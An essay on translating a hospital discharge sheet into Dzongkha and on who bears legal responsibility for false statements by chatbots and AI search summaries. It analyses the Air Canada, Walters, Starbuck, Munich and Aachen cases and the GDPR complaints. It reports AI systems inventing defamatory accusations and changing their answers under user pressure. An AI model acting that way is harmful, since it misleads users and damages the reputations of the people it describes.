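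With these figures, refusing the unreviewed translation protects 7 patients in 100 if the hospital calls an interpreter instead, and harms 20 in 100 if it hands over the English sheet. If the model were poor at Dzongkha and misled 40 patients in 100, refusing would be right in both cases. The hospital therefore needs to test the model's accuracy in Dzongkha, and a good score in Spanish isn't a substitute. The kind of misunderstanding also matters, because a woman who can't read her sheet knows she needs help and may ask a neighbour, whereas a woman with a fluent but wrong translation has no reason to ask anyone.

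The hospital should first try to reach an interpreter, possibly through a remote service. *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models* (Pennic, 2026) describes a company that is combining AI interpretation with human interpreters in more than 250 languages, although a Dzongkha speaker may not be free that evening. The interpreter can explain the three instructions and ask the patient to repeat them. This gives the conversation the communicative grounding that a sheet of paper lacks, because someone is there to correct any misunderstanding that comes to light. The written translation can follow once a translator has reviewed it.

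The hospital shouldn't ask the patient's twelve-year-old son to interpret. The regulation allows a child to interpret only as a temporary measure in an emergency, while staff look for a qualified interpreter. It allows an unqualified adult to interpret in similar emergencies, or when the patient requests it in private with a qualified interpreter present and the arrangement is appropriate.

If no interpreter answers, the hospital could delay the discharge, which is safer but occupies a bed and keeps a recovering woman from her family. It could also use pictures of the two medicines, with the ibuprofen crossed out. Even if the hospital refuses to use machine translation, she may use it herself at home by pointing her phone at the English sheet. That translation will be no better than the nurse's, and no one at the hospital will know what it said.

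The hospital could avoid much of this trouble by having a translator review 200 common discharge-sheet sentences in advance, since the sheets repeat the same ones. At five minutes each, the review would take about 17 hours per language. Staff could then assemble a sheet from approved sentences at any hour and check only the drug names, doses and dates, without needing a model to generate new sentences about drugs such as warfarin.

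## Who is responsible for what a language system says

If the woman with the Dzongkha discharge sheet takes ibuprofen because the translation left out a "not", it makes no sense to blame the software, although a human translator would be responsible for the same mistake.

### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Someone who tells a neighbour "The pharmacy is open until eight" takes responsibility for the claim. The neighbour can ask how the speaker knows, and can fairly complain after a wasted trip. Philosophers call the rule behind this a norm of assertion. In Timothy Williamson's version, people should assert only what they know, which would explain why "The pharmacy is open until eight, but I don't know whether it is" sounds odd. Robert Brandom puts more weight on what follows an assertion, when the speaker is committed to giving reasons if challenged and hearers may repeat the claim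 on the speaker's authority.

A chatbot's answer about the pharmacy has the same form as a person's, so readers tend to treat it the same way. That habit served them well when a person or an organisation was responsible for nearly everything they read. When a user objects, a model can produce reasons or an apology, but it has no reputation to lose and can't compensate anyone. Whether it can assert anything at all depends on whether it has intentions, which is disputed.

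In a footnote to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues offer a more practical test, based on whether the system or the organisation deploying it is accountable for the truth of the output. A station display passes because the railway company answers for what appears on it. The test is separate from accuracy, so even a very accurate chatbot fails if nobody answers for its errors.

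### Four candidates

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, using another company's model. A customer asks whether a cold remedy is safe with her blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot's draft answer is yes, which is wrong. A pharmacist glances at the draft and approves it, and the customer takes both medicines.

Only the developer can retrain the model, and improving it protects customers at every pharmacy that uses it. But the developer doesn't know what tablets a particular customer takes. If the developer had to pay for every false sentence, it might make the model refuse all health questions.

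The chain deployed the chatbot where people expect a pharmacist's advice, and it can test the system on the questions its customers ask. It is also the only company she has dealt with. But it can't inspect the model's training, and a single small shop might not be able to afford the testing.

The pharmacist knows enough to catch the error and could lose their licence for missing it. Courts reason similarly when they punish lawyers for citing invented cases in filings. The argument for holding the pharmacist responsible is weaker if the chain allows only ten seconds to check each answer, because the pharmacist then takes the blame for the chain's staffing decision.

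The customer could have read the leaflet in the box, and bearing the loss would encourage her to read it next time. But she asked because she didn't know, and a confident yes gave her no reason to look further.

More than one of the four can be liable for the same harm. The best-known rulings so far concern companies that offered the public a chatbot or an AI search feature.

### An airline's chatbot

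Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to its answer, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. In that answer, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

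*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treats a chatbot's incorrect answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should check one part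 of its website against another.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. The damages should have been $670.88 by the decision's own figures, because two of its sums are each wrong by $10 in Air Canada's favor. People also make mistakes in documents that look careful, but Rivers's name is on this one, so Moffatt would know whom to ask for a correction.

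The reasoning is persuasive, but a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms that it never produced. It also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether a language model wrote the answer. The chatbot gave that answer in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of the month.

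### A journalist who did not believe it

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

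Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 on three separate grounds, one of which was that the output had no defamatory meaning. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement can be defamatory under Georgia law only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the person. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT could produce fiction, would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it.

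Walters also failed to show fault. He argued that releasing a system known to hallucinate was negligent in itself. The court answered that OpenAI would then be liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its precautions industry-leading. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

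Goldman thinks the suit was hopeless and that other courts can learn little from it. He points out that if a standing disclaimer were enough to defeat a claim, no suit of this kind could succeed. He also notes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard the court used to judge it.

The outcome seems right, since the only reader in the case, Riehl, disbelieved the accusation. The reasoning about disclaimers is harder to extend to other readers. Riehl was suspicious largely because of what he knew about the foundation and the dates, while a stranger would have had only the disclaimer.

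The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over outputs from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, that allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault. According to Dataconomy, Google argues that he misused developer tools to induce hallucinations, and that he has not given his exact prompts or identified anyone who was misled. The Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026 in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). This does not mean Starbuck will win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported that Walters got past the same stage, but he later lost.

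Starbuck also claims, citing the chatbot as his source, that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the chatbot "can review and understand its own programming". Her caution is reasonable at this early stage, but a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, because chatbots can affirm falsehoods, as ChatGPT did when it described the invented Varghese decision as real.

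### Google's own statements

On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court (LG München I, 2026) went much further than the Georgia court had. When someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting AI Overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and gave readers advice. It had attributed other firms' conduct to the publisher, and the first source it listed was a law firm's warning that had nothing to do with the publisher.

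Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect "interferers", and that courts have long treated search engines as indirect. An indirect interferer normally has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges classed Google as a direct interferer because the AI overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure and claims that no linked page contained. They held that Google could have compared the text with those pages.

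In German law a statement means what an unbiased, sensible audience would take it to mean, whatever the speaker had in mind, so the judges did not need to decide whether the model intended anything. This standard is close to the public meaning that Stone and Stojnić defend. The absence of a human author did count against Google when the judges weighed free speech, because an opinion produced by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction.

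They also saw that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some checking to establish. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation.

The court refused one of the publisher's requests, which was to forbid the claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts by disreputable means. Neither of the two overviews made that claim. Readers might draw that conclusion themselves, but the judges would not forbid an opinion that readers form on their own. Google is therefore responsible for what the overviews state, but it is responsible for an unstated claim only if it is a claim of fact and the text forces readers to infer it.

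The ruling is an interim injunction, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google will appeal. Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand these summaries as drawn from other websites and that the operator supplies only the technical framework. But the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and someone who knows that a summary draws on other sites can still believe an accusation in it.

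In September, Aachen's regional court followed the Munich court. Pfitzer (2026) describes the case in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. Searching for the name of a doctor and former professor together with the German word for "suspension" brought up a long answer in Google's AI Mode about a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases, all of which involved another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, even after a letter from a lawyer. He then went to court and obtained an order within four weeks of discovering the error.

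The Aachen judges thought that Google could easily have found the mistake by confronting its own AI with the doctor's objections. That is a poor check, because models often change their answers when a user insists, so a professor with a real conviction might get the same result. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges proposed, is more reliable.

The German rulings conflict with the Walters decision less than they seem. German law does not require fault for an order to stop making a statement, while Walters sought damages and had to prove both fault and harm. In both German cases, Google had also received complaints and had not fixed the problem. Grünecker suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement it is.

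### What a reasonable reader does

The Georgia and Munich courts disagree about whether users can be expected to check what a system tells them. In the Georgia court's view, a reasonable user who has seen the disclaimers checks a claim before believing it. The Munich court held that users ordinarily have no reason to check an overview, because it is complete in itself and gives no hint that it may be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

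The Munich view fits the evidence on how people read better. The disclaimer in the German sunscreen experiment did not reliably lower trust. Techdirt cites a Pew Research Center finding that people click through from Google less often when the page includes an AI summary. Riehl, who knew the subject and distrusted the answer at once, was an unusual reader.

A legal standard can call for more care than the average person takes. Courts expect drivers to keep a safe distance even though many don't, and if courts expect readers to check a language system's answers, some may start doing so. But that expectation is fairest when the person who skips the check bears the loss, and in defamation someone else does. Suppose 1,000 people read a false accusation and 900 of them sensibly doubt it. The reasonable reader is not misled, yet 100 people believe the accusation, and one of them may be the victim's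 employer. A disclaimer on the screen doesn't protect the victim, who may never see the answer.

Courts could ask for better evidence than these two relied on. Companies can record how often users open the links in an answer, and a judge could order them to produce those figures for the product in dispute.

A company's advertising also affects what readers can reasonably believe. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Much of their case concerns delusions, suicide and violence, but it also includes dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The suits do not depend on whether a machine can make assertions, because people at the company made the statements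 about safety. If the states prove their case, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that users should have known better than to rely on ChatGPT.

### A duty to tell the truth

Defamation law protects reputations, and Moffatt's claim required a financial loss, so neither kind of claim helps a reader who comes away with a wrong date or an overstated finding. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2024) use the term *careless speech* for output that is plausible and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Each instance may do little harm, but they argue that the errors accumulate and degrade what a society knows.

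Wachter and her colleagues looked for duties to tell the truth in EU law and found only limited ones for particular sectors. They propose that companies providing language models should have a general duty to reduce careless speech through open and democratic processes. They cite as precedents the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and a German case about Google's autocomplete. The Munich judges also discussed a 2013 autocomplete ruling, in which Germany's highest civil court held Google responsible in principle for the suggestions its program forms, but generally only once the company knows of a possible violation.

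The most serious objection is that someone has to decide what is true. A regulator that can correct chatbots on vaccines could also correct them on the government's record, and many questions have no agreed answer. A duty about method would be safer than one about conclusions. It could require a company to test its system, show sources that support the text, and correct errors when people report them, without letting an official settle disputed questions.

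Another objection is that no model is free of errors, so a strict duty would amount to a ban. Techdirt argues that Google could respond to the Munich ruling by removing AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company has little to offer besides its chatbot. Techdirt also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make many uses of AI agents commercially unviable. For some uses that would be a good result, since a service that is profitable only when its victims bear the losses may not be worth having. The objection has little force against a duty to take reasonable care, because a company can meet that duty even if its model still makes mistakes. Even that duty would need careful drafting, because if only false statements counted, companies could best avoid liability by offering a chatbot that answered almost nothing.

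### Invented facts about real people

Article 5 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. The Austrian privacy group noyb invoked the article in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person.

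In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had invented a story in which he was convicted of murdering two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, and these true details make it more believable to people who know him.

A complaint of this kind has an advantage over a defamation suit, because Holmen doesn't have to find a reader who believed the story. But its scope is narrower, since the GDPR protects only natural persons and the Munich publisher could not rely on it.

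The accuracy principle also suits registers better than language models. A clerk can correct a date in a register, but a model has no such entry, and changing its parameters can affect unrelated answers. In noyb's view, a company whose system can't produce accurate data about people should not use it for that purpose. This is too strict if it means that a single error rules a system out, since the law requires reasonable steps. But noyb is right that a general disclaimer does not correct inaccurate data. For a date of birth, a reasonable step is to have the system look the date up in a reliable source or decline to give one.
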